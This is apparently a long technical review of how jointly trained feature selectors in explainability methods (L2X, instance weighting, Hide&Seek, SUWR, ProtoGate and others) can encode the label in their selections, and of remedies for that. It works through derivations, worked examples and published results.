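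Even when the predictor is trained on random selections, the ideal mask depends on the label, so a selector that receives only the text can at best minimise the expected loss. In their main experiments, Bai and colleagues explain a black-box model and give the selector that model's output as an extra input. The selector therefore has the answer before it makes its selection, and by the definition of the ideal mask, it does best by highlighting evidence that agrees with that answer.

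The guarantee is therefore best understood as ruling out arbitrary codes. If the predictor has learned the correct probabilities, a selector gains nothing by highlighting the first word to mean "positive". That may be enough for someone who wants to know which words support the model's answer. But the accuracy of the whole system can still greatly overstate how strongly the highlighted words support the answer by themselves. To avoid this, the selector would have to choose without seeing the inputs it leaves out.

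## Does reweighting the training examples work, and how do the two remedies compare?

Random-mask training mostly uses masks that no good selector would choose. To reduce that waste, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) proposed instance weighting as a supplement in *Why is Attention Not So Attentive?*, an earlier version of their 2021 paper. The predictor still learns from the selector's own masks, but some training examples count more than others. The weighting is meant to ensure that the mask alone carries no information about the label in the weighted data. The idea comes from work on sample selection bias, the error that arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter a dataset.

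### Where the weights come from

The derivation starts from an imaginary collection of examples, each with an input $x$, a label $y$ and a mask $m$. Only some of them reach the training data, and an indicator $S$ equals 1 for those that do. Let $Q$ stand for probabilities in the imaginary collection and $P$ for probabilities in the training data. Bai and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The training data are the part of the collection with $S=1$, so $P(\cdot)=Q(\cdot\mid S=1)$.
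2. In the full collection, mask and label are independent: $Q(y\mid m)=Q(y)$.
3. An example's chance of reaching the training data depends only on its label and mask, and is never zero: $Q(S=1\mid x,y,m)=Q(S=1\mid y,m)>0$.
4. The overall shares of each mask and each label are the same in both: $P(m)=Q(m)$ and $P(y)=Q(y)$.

The weight for each training example is

$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid m)}$$

The first and fourth assumptions let us write this as $Q(y)/Q(y\mid m,S=1)$. Bayes' rule expands the denominator:

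$$w=\frac{Q(y)\,Q(S=1\mid m)}{Q(S=1\mid y,m)\,Q(y\mid m)}$$

By the second assumption, $Q(y\mid m)$ equals $Q(y)$, so the two cancel. By the fourth, knowing the mask alone doesn't change the chance of selection, so $Q(S=1\mid m)$ equals $Q(S=1)$. This leaves

$$w=\frac{Q(S=1)}{Q(S=1\mid y,m)}$$

An example whose combination of mask and label reaches the training data half as often as the average therefore gets a weight of 2. The third assumption allows us to add $x$ to the condition in the denominator, and Bayes' rule then gives

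$$w=\frac{Q(x,y,m)}{P(x,y,m)}$$

When we average the weighted loss over the training data, $P(x,y,m)$ cancels and the result is the ordinary average loss over the imaginary collection:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\mathcal{L}]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathcal{L}]$$

So the predictor can learn as if mask and label were independent, although it only ever receives examples in which they are not.

### Restoring the balance

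In an example with 100 texts, half are positive. The selector highlights the first word in 45 positive and 5 negative texts, and the last word in 5 positive and 45 negative ones. Among texts with the first word highlighted, 90% are positive, so each positive text gets a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ and each negative one gets $0.5/0.1=5$.

| Highlighted word | Label | Texts | Weight | Weighted total |
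|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | positive | 45 | 0.56 | 25 |
| First | negative | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Last | positive | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Last | negative | 45 | 0.56 | 25 |

A predictor that reads the code and answers with 90% confidence has an average log loss of 0.325 on the original data. On the weighted data, the same answers give a loss of 1.204, worse than the 0.693 from answering 50% every time, so learning the code no longer helps.

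Reweighting makes the estimate less reliable. Ten of the 100 texts carry half of the total weight, so an average over all 100 is about as precise as one over 36 equally weighted texts. If the code were right 99% of the time, the one exception would get a weight of 50, and the average would be about as precise as one over four texts. Capping the weights would steady the estimate but leave some of the code in place. With a cap of 3, the five negative texts in the first group would count as 15, and a text with a highlighted first word would still have a 62.5% chance of a positive label.

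### Estimating the weights during training

With two possible masks, we can find $P(y\mid m)$ by counting. With ten words chosen from 400, almost every mask in the training data is unique, so counting is useless. Bai and colleagues instead train a classifier that receives only the mask and predicts the label. They train it in alternation with the rest of the model, for example like this:

1. The selector produces masks for a batch of texts.
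2. The mask classifier learns to predict the labels from those masks alone.
3. For each text, the overall share of its label, divided by the probability that the classifier gives to that label, becomes the weight.
4. The selector and predictor update on the weighted loss, and the next batch begins.

In the fourth step, the weight should be held constant when the selector updates. Otherwise the selector could lower the loss by choosing masks with small weights. Those are the masks from which the classifier can predict the label, so the correction would encourage the code it is supposed to prevent.

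Bai and colleagues warn that the classifier may need careful tuning, because $P(y\mid m)$ changes as the selector changes throughout training. Suppose the first word is highlighted in 60 positive and 40 negative texts, but the classifier still uses an earlier estimate of 55% positive. Positive texts then get a weight of 0.91 and negative texts 1.11, which leaves the weighted group about 55% positive. The predictor can learn this remaining association, and the selector can strengthen it before the classifier updates its estimate.

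### When the mask matches the label perfectly

Now suppose the selector highlights the first word in all 50 positive texts and the last word in all 50 negative ones. Each mask determines the label, so $P(y\mid m)=1$ and every text gets a weight of 0.5. Halving all the weights doesn't change which predictions are best. To break the link between mask and label, reweighting would need some negative texts with the first word highlighted, and the data has none. The example violates the third assumption, which requires every combination of mask and label to have some chance of appearing.

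*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* gives an example of the same problem. The label is the sum of two independent inputs, each 0 or 1. The selector shows the first input if both are 1, the second if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. It hides 62.5% of the inputs on average, yet the predictor can always give the right sum because each mask occurs with only one label. Reweighting the training examples would change how much each sum counts in training, but each mask would still identify the sum.

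The method is therefore better at preventing a code than at removing one. If an accident early in training puts the highlight on the first word in 55% of positive and 45% of negative texts, weights of 0.91 and 1.11 cancel the association, so training doesn't push the selector to strengthen it. If weighting began only after the shortcut was complete, there would be no texts left that break the pattern and could be given more weight.

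Giving the selector the black-box model's output makes a complete shortcut much easier. A selector that has to work out the label from the text will make mistakes, and these supply the rare combinations that weighting needs. In the five-word example, the majority of the middle words gives the wrong label in 10.4% of texts, and those texts get a weight of about 4.8. But in the main experiments by Bai and colleagues, the selector receives the output that serves as the label, so it can encode the label without error. They correctly argue that the method still needs no access to the model's inner workings, since anyone who can query the model can obtain its output, but this doesn't reduce the risk of a shortcut.

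### Codes that weighting leaves alone

Even when every mask occurs with both labels, independence between mask and label is a weak requirement. Whatever the selector does, the weighted data have the distribution

$$P(m)\,P(y)\,P(x\mid y,m)$$

The first two factors pair masks and labels as if at random. The third factor is unchanged, so each pairing still has the texts that the selector assigned to it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their third assumption may fail when the text influences selection other than through the label.

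Reweighting can fail when a selector encodes the label in the combination of mask and content. Nearly every long review contains both "and" and "the", so a selector could highlight an "and" in positive reviews and a "the" in negative ones. Because the positions of these words vary between reviews, a classifier that receives only the highlighted positions learns almost nothing about the label. The weights therefore all stay close to 1, and the predictor learns that a visible "and" means "positive". Random-mask training would prevent this, because it would show "and" about equally often in both kinds of review.

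Weighting also leaves the predictor overconfident about sensible words. In the five-word example, weighting succeeds against a selector that uses the first and last words as a code, making the code worthless, with a loss of 0.693. But it changes nothing for a selector that highlights a random middle word on the majority's side, because the highlighted position is independent of the label and every weight is exactly 1. The predictor remains 89.6% confident, when the word alone justifies 80%. Weighting also fails to remove a code that uses the word's position to signal whether all three middle words agree, because that code affects the predictor's confidence and doesn't indicate which label is correct.

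The condition in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* would rule out all of these selectors, because it doesn't allow the choice of inputs to depend on the values of any input left out. Bai and colleagues first considered making the mask independent of both the text and the label, but judged this intractable, so their instance weighting aims just to make it independent of the label. They claim only that this mitigates the shortcut "partially", which seems right.

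### The default tokens after each remedy

Bai and colleagues repeated their default-token experiment with both remedies. Attention could again reach only the first five words of each film review and four meaningless tokens. The table shows the total percentage of attention on the four tokens.

| Encoder | Label | No remedy | Pretraining | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | positive | 68.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
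| Pooling | negative | 93.5 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| RCNN | positive | 17.0 | 2.6 | 20.5 |
| RCNN | negative | 85.2 | 15.7 | 20.8 |

Both remedies work well by this measure. Every share is far below the 44% that uniform attention would give. The only one that rose was the RCNN's share for positive reviews, which went from 17.0% to 20.5% with weighting.

The gap between the classes is again more informative than the size of the shares. With no remedy, the gap was 25 percentage points for pooling and 68 for the RCNN. Pretraining left a gap of about 13 or 14 points with either encoder, while weighting left less than half a point. The RCNN with weighting still puts a fifth of its attention on useless tokens, but the share is about the same for both classes. This fits the design of weighting, which removes the reward for a link between mask and label but does not specifically discourage useless tokens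 that appear equally in both classes.

With pooling, almost all of the 20.6% of attention that pretraining leaves in negative reviews is on one token, "C", which gets 20.2% of the attention in negative reviews and 2.3% in positive ones. The frozen predictor may be slightly more likely to predict "negative" when its input contains "C", and the selector may have learned to use this.

Weighting's near-perfect balance may be partly an effect of averaging, because the figures are means over ten runs and codes that differed between runs would cancel out. The runs agreed with one another before the remedies, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The individual tokens differ by only about two percentage points between classes, so any code that remained in most runs would have to vary a good deal from run to run.

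Bai and colleagues give the shares of attention after each remedy but not the accuracy of the repaired models, so we can't tell how much of the hidden information stopped getting through. In the 2020 version, a pooling model with no attention, which read only the same five words and four tokens, correctly classified 71.7% of the training reviews, while the attention model reached 99.5%. A remedy that removed the code should probably have narrowed that gap.

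### Post-hoc accuracy on text and images

In their main test, Bai and colleagues applied both remedies to L2X and used it to explain convolutional networks on four datasets. The explanations selected 10 words on IMDB, 5 words on Yelp (reviews of businesses), 25 pixels on MNIST threes and eights, and 64 pixels on pullovers and shirts from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The researchers replaced hidden words with a padding symbol and hidden pixels with their average values. The table shows post-hoc accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

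| Method | IMDB | Yelp | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 89.2 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 77.3 |
| L2X given the output | 48.8 | 77.8 | 94.9 | 85.3 |
| L2X given the output, with pretraining | 97.1 | 99.0 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| L2X given the output, with weighting | 94.3 | 87.7 | 99.8 | 95.4 |
| AIL | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

AIL is an adversarial method from 2020 that also gives its selector the output, and in addition uses the black-box model's gradients.

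The second row shows that giving L2X the answer on IMDB lowered its post-hoc accuracy from 89.2% to 48.8%, about what it would score if the black-box model returned the same class for every selection. Bai and colleagues found that the selected words included common but meaningless ones such as "and", along with rare words that the model replaces with a single shared symbol for unknown words. They attribute this to combinatorial shortcuts. Their explanation is convincing, since extra information about the answer should make it easier to find words that support it. On images, however, the same input improved L2X by 3.5 and 8 percentage points without any remedy, so knowing the output can help a selector as well as lead it to encode the answer in its selections.

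We should compare the remedies with L2X given the output, because then only one thing changes. Weighting improves on it for all four datasets, by between 4.9 and 45.5 percentage points. Pretraining improves on it for three, but lowers the MNIST result from 94.9% to 66.3%. The comparison with ordinary L2X may matter more to a user who wants a better explanation. Each remedy beats ordinary L2X on three datasets. On Yelp, weighting is half a point worse than ordinary L2X, but the results table doesn't include the variation between runs, so a gap that small may be chance.

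Pretraining does better on text, by 2.8 points on IMDB and 11.3 on Yelp, while weighting does better on images, by 33.5 points on MNIST and 6 on Fashion-MNIST. Bai and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform comparably to AIL. This holds if we take the better method for each dataset, but neither remedy alone is as consistent as AIL, whose lowest score is 97.8%. Someone could train both and keep the one with the higher post-hoc accuracy, since that measure needs no true labels, but they would then need a different measure to check the result.

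### Why would text and images differ?

Bai and colleagues say the split arises because a few random words reveal more than a few random pixels. They suggest this makes the relationship between a selection and the label smoother for text, and easier for pretraining to learn. They also think the problem is worse on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST because the digits are less well aligned than the clothes.

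The first part is plausible for masks as sparse as these. If 40 of an image's 784 pixels distinguish an eight from a three, then 25 random pixels will include about one of those 40 on average. One such pixel is a poor clue because the position of a stroke varies with each person's handwriting, whereas one sentiment word is often enough for a good guess about a review.

But the two image tests also differ in how many pixels the selections show, with 3% of the image on MNIST and 8% on Fashion-MNIST. If the random masks in pretraining were as sparse as the selections, the predictor would have had a harder task on MNIST even with perfectly aligned digits. Showing the same number of pixels in both tests would help to separate the two explanations.

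Later work suggests that images themselves aren't the problem. Ellinson and colleagues also used threes and eights, and they tested REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks that show about half of the pixels. In each image, they marked the four patches of 3 × 3 pixels that each method rated most important. Only REAL-X and their own method consistently picked out the arcs on the left, which are present in an eight and absent in a three. A random mask that shows half of the image would show about 20 of the 40 distinguishing pixels in the example above.

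This comparison is limited because Ellinson and colleagues judged the patches by eye in a few example images and didn't measure post-hoc accuracy with a separate black-box model. REAL-X also trains its selector differently and doesn't give it the output. Still, the comparison makes the 66.3% look more like a failure of one version of random-mask training, probably related to very sparse masks, than evidence against random-mask training in general.

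The explanation from random pixels also doesn't help much in understanding why weighting does worse than pretraining on text. With weighting, the predictor trains on the selector's own masks, so what random words reveal shouldn't matter much. One possibility is that useful words can appear anywhere in a text, which makes the mask classifier's task harder and its weights poor. Another is that text offers many codes of the "and" and "the" kind, which pretraining can correct but weighting can't. A pixel has only a brightness, so a selector has fewer values to build such a code from. But weighting must have disrupted most of whatever L2X had learned on IMDB, given the rise from 48.8% to 94.3%, so codes in the words could account for only part of the difference. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

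Which remedy works better may also depend on the predictor's design. Weighting, unlike pretraining, was more stable with simple predictors than with powerful ones. Bai and colleagues note the same pattern in the default-token results, where pretraining left less attention on the default tokens than weighting did with the RCNN, but more with pooling.

### What the scores leave open

High post-hoc accuracy doesn't prove that a remedy has removed the shortcut. One of the IMDB examples is a review of an Australian film of *Macbeth*, which the black-box model wrongly classifies as positive. Ordinary L2X selected words including "a vacant effort", and this counted as a failure because the model predicted "negative" from them. L2X given the output tended to pick words like "and" or "Aussie", and this counted as a success because the model still predicted "positive". The selections after both remedies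 also counted as successes, so in this case the repaired explanations and the faulty one score the same.

Over a whole dataset, meaningless words will match the model's output less often, so the 48.8% is a clear warning. The higher scores are harder to interpret, because a selector given the output can pick whatever pushes the model towards it. L2X given the output also reached 94.9% on MNIST with nothing to stop its selections from acting as a code, so an unprotected method can score in the nineties. The default-token experiment is more direct evidence about shortcuts, though it covers one dataset under artificial conditions.

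The evidence for instance weighting still comes almost entirely from Bai and colleagues' experiments, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Researchers have taken up random-mask training more widely, mainly through REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues compared eight algorithms in 2026, including REAL-X, but none of the eight reweighted its training examples.

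## Can the selector and predictor be trained together without the shortcut?

Random-mask training avoids arbitrary codes by training the predictor without the selector's masks. Reweighting allows joint training, but it can't undo a code that every example follows. Several groups have looked for other ways to train the two together. The oldest attempts come from rationalisation, where Yu, Chang, Zhang and Jaakkola described the problem in 2019 and named it degeneration.

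### Penalising what the selection leaves behind

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* attributes degeneration to a predictor powerful enough to use any pattern that differs between the labels, and a selector that learns to supply meaningless patterns. The selector might highlight a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones, leaving the words that express the sentiment in the unselected text.

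Yu and colleagues used this to design a remedy called complement control. A second predictor receives only the unselected text and tries to predict the label. Training rewards the selector for helping the first predictor and for making the second one fail. A selector that highlights only a full stop does badly, because the second predictor can still use "dull" to predict the label. If the selected words leave visible gaps in its input, the second predictor can also read the code, since a gap at the first word is as informative as the first word alone.

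AIL, the adversarial method that did consistently well in Bai and colleagues' tests, applies the same idea to black-box models. It trains a second predictor to reproduce the model's output from the unselected inputs, and trains the selector to prevent this.

Bai and colleagues object that this can favour repetition over complementary evidence. Suppose inputs $a$ and $a'$ are collinear, so that each determines the other, and the same is true of $b$ and $b'$. If the mask can show two inputs, $a$ and $b$ are the most informative choice. But this leaves the second predictor with $a'$ and $b'$, which are just as informative. The selector may therefore learn to choose $a$ and $a'$ instead.

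For example, suppose each review states a beer's taste twice, on a scale of four equally likely grades, and its smell twice, as good or bad. The label combines the two grades, so it takes 3 bits to identify, 2 for taste and 1 for smell. The table gives each predictor's remaining uncertainty about the label.

| Statements shown | First predictor | Second predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and smell | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
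| Taste twice | 1 bit | 2 bits | −1 |
| Smell twice | 2 bits | 1 bit | +1 |

If training minimises the difference, the selector will show the taste twice and never the smell, so the first predictor will have to guess the smell. If the second predictor had less than half the weight of the first, training would favour the complementary pair again. AIL's high post-hoc accuracy doesn't answer the objection, because ten words repeating the same praise are enough for a black-box model to classify a film review as positive.

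Later remedies also gave an extra module access to the full text. According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the most successful is FR (2022), in which the selector and predictor share one encoder.

### A full stop that predicts the label

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* argues that these remedies addressed the shortcut without examining how it arises. It explains that a pattern $T$ can be independent of the label $Y$ in the original data, so that $P(Y\mid T)=P(Y)$, but become correlated with $Y$ through selection. For example, a full stop appears in positive and negative reviews alike. But the predictor only receives the text that a selector $g$ picks, so it learns $P(Y\mid T,g)$. If $g$ happens to pick the full stop more often from positive reviews, the full stop predicts a positive label in the predictor's training data.

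In one hand-picked example, a standard rationalisation model correctly classified a review as positive about a beer's appearance. The selector had highlighted only a full stop, and none of the description of the beer's colour and head.

To show how easily a predictor can learn from such patterns, the researchers used beer reviews labeled for aroma. They trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each text, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a predictor on the selected pieces. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts was right only about 58% of the time when given the same pieces. They conclude that the pieces contain little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned from meaningless patterns.

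The 95% probably reflects memorisation more than sampling bias. If the selector's choices were consistently linked to the label, that link should carry over to new reviews, because the same selector picks the text there too. But the researchers report that the predictor did not generalise well to the validation set. The training set has about 30,000 reviews averaging 144 words, so each piece has around 14 words, usually enough to identify the review it came from. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the pieces contain, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would help, because a predictor that still reached 95% would have to be memorising.

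### An attacker that looks for the code

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, the attacker, to prevent the shortcut. The attacker has the same design as the selector but the opposite objective. With two classes, each training round works as follows.

1. The selector picks text from a review, and the predictor and selector learn to predict the label from it as usual.
2. The attacker picks other text from the same review.
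3. The predictor learns to answer 50% for each class when it receives the attacker's text.
4. The attacker updates while the other two stay fixed. It learns to pick text that makes the predictor give the wrong label.

Suppose the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive". The attacker can then reverse the prediction for a negative review by picking a full stop from it, which shows that the predictor relies on something both classes contain. The third step pushes the predictor's answer for a full stop back towards 50%. If the predictor relies on "delicious", the attacker will rarely find that word in a negative review.

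Some negative reviews do contain real praise, and the attacker will find it. The paper calculates what happens then. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector shows a positive word, and $P_2$ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker shows the same word. The predictor settles on a probability of

$$\frac{P_1+0.5\,P_2}{P_1+P_2}$$

that the review is positive. Real praise should be at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the result is never below 75%, and the predictor still treats praise as positive.

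But the same calculation applies to a code. If the selector shows a full stop in every positive review and the attacker shows one in every negative review, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both 1, and the predictor settles on 75% for the full stop. The code then has a log loss of 0.288, compared with 0.693 for guessing, so it is still useful under the correction. The correction works by making a better option available, since a word that never appears in the other class can bring the loss down to zero.

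The attack results suggest that this is often enough. Against ordinary joint training, the attacker reversed the prediction in a very high share of the beer reviews. With the correction, its success rate stayed around 50%. If a code at 75% confidence had survived, the attacker would have succeeded almost every time, so the correction had probably removed the codes it could find. The high rate before the correction is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a review that praises a beer's smell may criticise its taste, and the attacker can use that criticism.

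The main test compared the words each method selected, about 10% of the text, with the words people had marked as the reasons for the label. The F1 score in this table combines the share of marked words that the method selected with the share of selected words that were marked.

| Reviews | Standard | Standard with attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
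| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

The researchers also tested selections of 20% and 30% on the beer reviews, and the attacker improved the score in all 24 comparisons. Each text result comes from a single random seed, so small gains such as 57.1 to 57.3 mean little, but chance would be unlikely to favour the attacker every time. On hotel service, the score rose by 13.6 points while accuracy fell slightly, from 97.5% to 97.0%, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the selections had improved. On two graph tasks with five seeds each, standard training gained 3.6 and 1.4 points with the attacker, both within one standard deviation of the results without it.

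The scores are still modest even with FR and the attacker together, and the F1 score on hotel service was below 50. Some of the gap may come from people and models relying on different words, but the method doesn't guarantee that the remaining selections are free of codes.

### Replacing hidden inputs with plausible values

A predictor can read a mask only if it can tell which inputs are missing. Hide&Seek, the method that Ellinson and colleagues introduced alongside their bound on missed switches, tries to disguise the missing inputs. The predictor receives

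$$z=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot\hat x$$

where $m$ is the mask and each entry of $\hat x$ is a random draw from the values of that input in the training data. If a café sold 10 coffees today and the random draw is 20, a mask of 1 passes on 10, a mask of 0 passes on 20, and a mask of 0.7 passes on 13. Since the formula is smooth, ordinary gradients can train the selector and predictor together. An input counts as selected if its mask is above 0.5.

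The penalty on the mask starts at zero and grows with the square of the time elapsed, reaching half its final strength after 71% of the training. The predictor can therefore learn which inputs are useful before the penalty puts much pressure on the selector to hide any. The average F1 score for finding the important inputs on six synthetic tasks was 97.3 with this schedule and 82.9 when the penalty grew linearly.

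In the café example, a jointly trained selector could hide the temperature on warm days, and the predictor could learn that a zero means "warm". Hide&Seek replaces the hidden temperature with a realistic one instead of a zero. If 30% of days are cold, 30% of the replacements will be cold-day temperatures, and the predictor will apply the wrong profit margins to those days, so hiding the temperature makes the predictions worse.

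Ellinson and colleagues show that the best replacements are draws from the distribution of the hidden inputs given the selected ones. If $S$ is the selected set and $\bar S$ the rest, then

$$p(x_S)\,p(\hat x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=p(x)$$

The altered examples then have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so the replaced values can't be identified from them. A selector that highlights the first word for "positive" and the last word for "negative" could not pass the label to the predictor through its choice of position.

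However, the equation treats $S$ as fixed in advance, but a selector chooses it after reading the whole input. In the five-word example, suppose the selector shows the second word when it agrees with the majority of the middle words, and the third word otherwise. The second word is then hidden when it would probably have been misleading, and the word drawn to replace it is often right. With ideal draws, a predictor that trusts the second word is right 86.5% of the time, although the real second word is right only 80% of the time. Ideal draws therefore stop the selector from using the position of a meaningless word as a code, but they still leave it some room to do part of the classification.

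### When replacements give themselves away

Ideal draws are hard to produce because they require a model of how all the inputs depend on one another. Hide&Seek therefore draws each replacement independently of the other inputs, which can let the selector signal the label to the predictor again when inputs are correlated. Suppose a dataset includes readings from two thermometers on the same wall. If one reads 27°C and the other 8°C, one is almost certainly a replacement. The selector could show both readings to signal "positive" and hide one to signal "negative".

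The signal weakens quickly as the correlation falls. If two normally distributed inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they differ by more than 0.9 in about 4% of real examples, but in 52% of examples where one has been replaced with an independent value. With a correlation of 0.1, the figures are 50% and 52%, so the predictor learns almost nothing from a mismatch.

To test this, Ellinson and colleagues gave every pair of the eleven inputs in their synthetic tasks the same correlation, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Averaged over the three tasks with a switch, Hide&Seek selected the switch in at least 99.4% of examples at every level. The selector and predictor evidently didn't learn the code that the thermometers make possible. To use it, the predictor would have to learn the normal relations among the inputs and detect violations of them, which is much harder than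 detecting a zero. Completely hiding the switch also brought little reward, lowering the penalty by at most 0.027 per example. However, the test covered only one kind of shortcut, with one run per task at each level.

They also tried to approximate the ideal draws more closely with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the inputs that preserve their correlations. The results were no better, and on one switch task the share of important inputs found fell from 98% to 89%. Ellinson and colleagues point out that knockoffs preserve the right distribution only for a fixed selection, but the selector's choice depends on the data.

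Real correlations caused more trouble. The table shows F1 scores for finding the important inputs in the credit-card records with synthetic labels.

| Task | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Four inputs, squared and added | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Four other inputs | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| First switch task | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Second switch task | 81 | 74 | 66 |
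| Third switch task | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek has the best scores on the switch tasks, where the code in a missing switch hurts INVASE. The second task has no switch to leave out, and INVASE found 100% of the important inputs while Hide&Seek found 67%. Of the inputs Hide&Seek selected, 26% were irrelevant. Like REAL-X, it still predicted the labels slightly better than INVASE did (AUROC 0.885 against 0.863), so it too probably lost little by choosing the wrong month's bill. Blocking a code doesn't prevent this kind of confusion, and it isn't clear why INVASE avoided it.

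Adding inputs also lowered the scores. With 89 irrelevant inputs added to the original eleven, all independent, Hide&Seek's F1 scores on the three switch tasks were 66, 77 and 70. INVASE scored 53, 63 and 84. Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models raised its scores to 73, 79 and 75. Training ten models is practical because Hide&Seek took about five seconds to run on the original tasks, while INVASE took more than an hour.

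The continuous mask can still pass information about unselected inputs to the predictor. An input with a mask of 0.4 counts as unselected, but the value that reaches the predictor has a correlation of about 0.55 with the original. This may rarely matter in the synthetic tasks, where the learned masks closely followed the true rules. With other data, it would be safer to retest the predictor with every unselected mask set to zero.

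### Choosing without looking

Hide&Seek lets the selector read everything and tries to keep it from passing on too much. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, instead restrict what the selector can read. Their condition for a selection without leakage, introduced earlier, says that the choice may depend only on the values it reveals. They meet it with a method called sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR:

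1. The selector starts with every input hidden and chooses one to reveal.
2. It reads the revealed value and decides whether to stop.
3. If it continues, it chooses another input, using only the values revealed so far.
4. When it stops or reaches a fixed limit, the predictor answers from the revealed inputs.

The selector can't hide an input after revealing it. A value that was never revealed therefore can't have influenced any decision, and the final selection can't carry information about it. This guarantee comes from the procedure, so it holds however the networks are trained.

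In the five-word example, SUWR could always reveal the second and third words. If they agree, it stops, and their shared direction is right 94% of the time. If they disagree, it also reveals the fourth word. Overall, it is right 89.6% of the time, the same as with joint training, but it reveals 2.32 words on average, while the code needed only one. With a limit of one word, SUWR could be right at most 80% of the time.

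The selector must always make its first choice without regard to the text, which Oosterhuis and colleagues accept as an unavoidable consequence of their definition. Suppose a selector can show only one word, and it shows the second word if that word is positive and a different word if it is negative. Showing a different word then reveals that the hidden second word is negative. If all combinations of values are possible, the selector can avoid this only by choosing which word to show without regard to the text.

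They compared existing methods with the best result possible without leakage. Their task had ten yes-or-no inputs, and so only 1,024 input combinations, which let them closely approximate the lowest leak-free error for any average number of selected inputs. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, an attention-based model for tables, all had lower error than this limit. TabNet predicted the labels perfectly from two inputs, although the label depended on all ten. SUWR's error stayed close to the limit but did not fall below it.

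This is strong evidence that the four methods leak by Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition. It doesn't show that all four use arbitrary codes, because a selector that predicts the label itself and then selects features that support its prediction also beats the limit. The comparison didn't include Hide&Seek, which came later. Its selector reads the whole input, so it doesn't meet their condition either.

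On the synthetic tasks with a switch, SUWR selected the switch in every example and learned to reveal it first, which makes sense because the switch determines what to look at next. It found at least 97% of the important inputs. It also made better predictions on new data than the four other methods, possibly because a code gives a model more ways to overfit. But on the first switch task, 20% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with 10% for INVASE.

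SUWR revealed images of clothes one nine-pixel patch at a time. It recognised one pair of trousers from two patches, and a bag from three patches on its edges and an empty one above it. A user can follow how the prediction changes with each patch, which a finished mask doesn't show.

### A predictor with nothing to train

A code also requires a predictor that can learn what the code means, so *ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a predictor with no trainable parameters. The method is meant for biomedical tables with thousands of measurements but few patients. The selector masks a patient's measurements. The predictor then sorts the stored patients by how similar their masked measurements are to this patient's, and predicts the most common label among the closest. During training, a smooth version of the sorting lets gradients reach the selector, which learns to place patients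 with the same label close together.

Jiang and colleagues argue that such a predictor can't adapt to the selector, and that this eliminates the shortcut. They overlook that the selector also masks the stored patients. Suppose two genes have a value of about 5 in everyone. If the selector shows only the first gene for sick patients and only the second for healthy ones, the masked values are about (5, 0) and (0, 5). The selector can then determine a new patient's nearest neighbours, and so the predicted label, by choosing which gene to show, even though neither gene's value is related to the disease. The predictor needs no training for this, because the stored patients' masks already match their labels. Applying the new patient's mask to all the stored patients would prevent this, because everyone would then be compared on the same genes.

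The experiments don't settle whether ProtoGate learns such codes. On seven real datasets, with 62 to 197 patients or samples each, it had the best average rank for accuracy among the methods tested. On the colon dataset, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary nearest-neighbour method without a selector. The selector must account for most of that gain, but it reads every measurement, so the gain could come from choosing good genes or from encoding its own prediction in the selection.

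The synthetic tests are more relevant because the important inputs are known. Jiang and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy and by how well they selected those inputs. On one task, the LSPIN method ranked first in accuracy but sixth out of ten in selection, which is a warning sign of a shortcut. ProtoGate never ranked higher in accuracy than in selection. This is reassuring, but ranks depend on which methods are compared, and a method that did equally badly on both measures would also pass this check.

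### What each design gives up

The attacker and Hide&Seek both let the selector search the whole input for the best evidence, but neither can guarantee that the selector's choice reveals nothing about the label. The attacker also distorts the predictor's confidence, which can end up at 75% for a word that is equally common in both classes. Hide&Seek replaces the inputs the predictor doesn't receive with random values, and the predictor has more difficulty when there are many of them.

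ProtoGate uses a less flexible predictor. It suits problems in which similar patients tend to have the same diagnosis, and it provides actual patients for comparison with each prediction. However, unless the way it masks the stored patients is changed, it does not reliably prevent the selector from encoding the answer in its choice of features.

SUWR is the only method with a proof that covers a selector in actual use, and how much it has to reveal depends on how predictable the location of the evidence is. If a 231-word review has a single telling word that could be anywhere, and the other words give no hint of where it is, SUWR has to reveal 116 words on average to find it, and all of them remain in the explanation. SUWR suits patient records much better, because a doctor can reasonably start with the same blood test for everyone and use the result to choose which scan to look at next.

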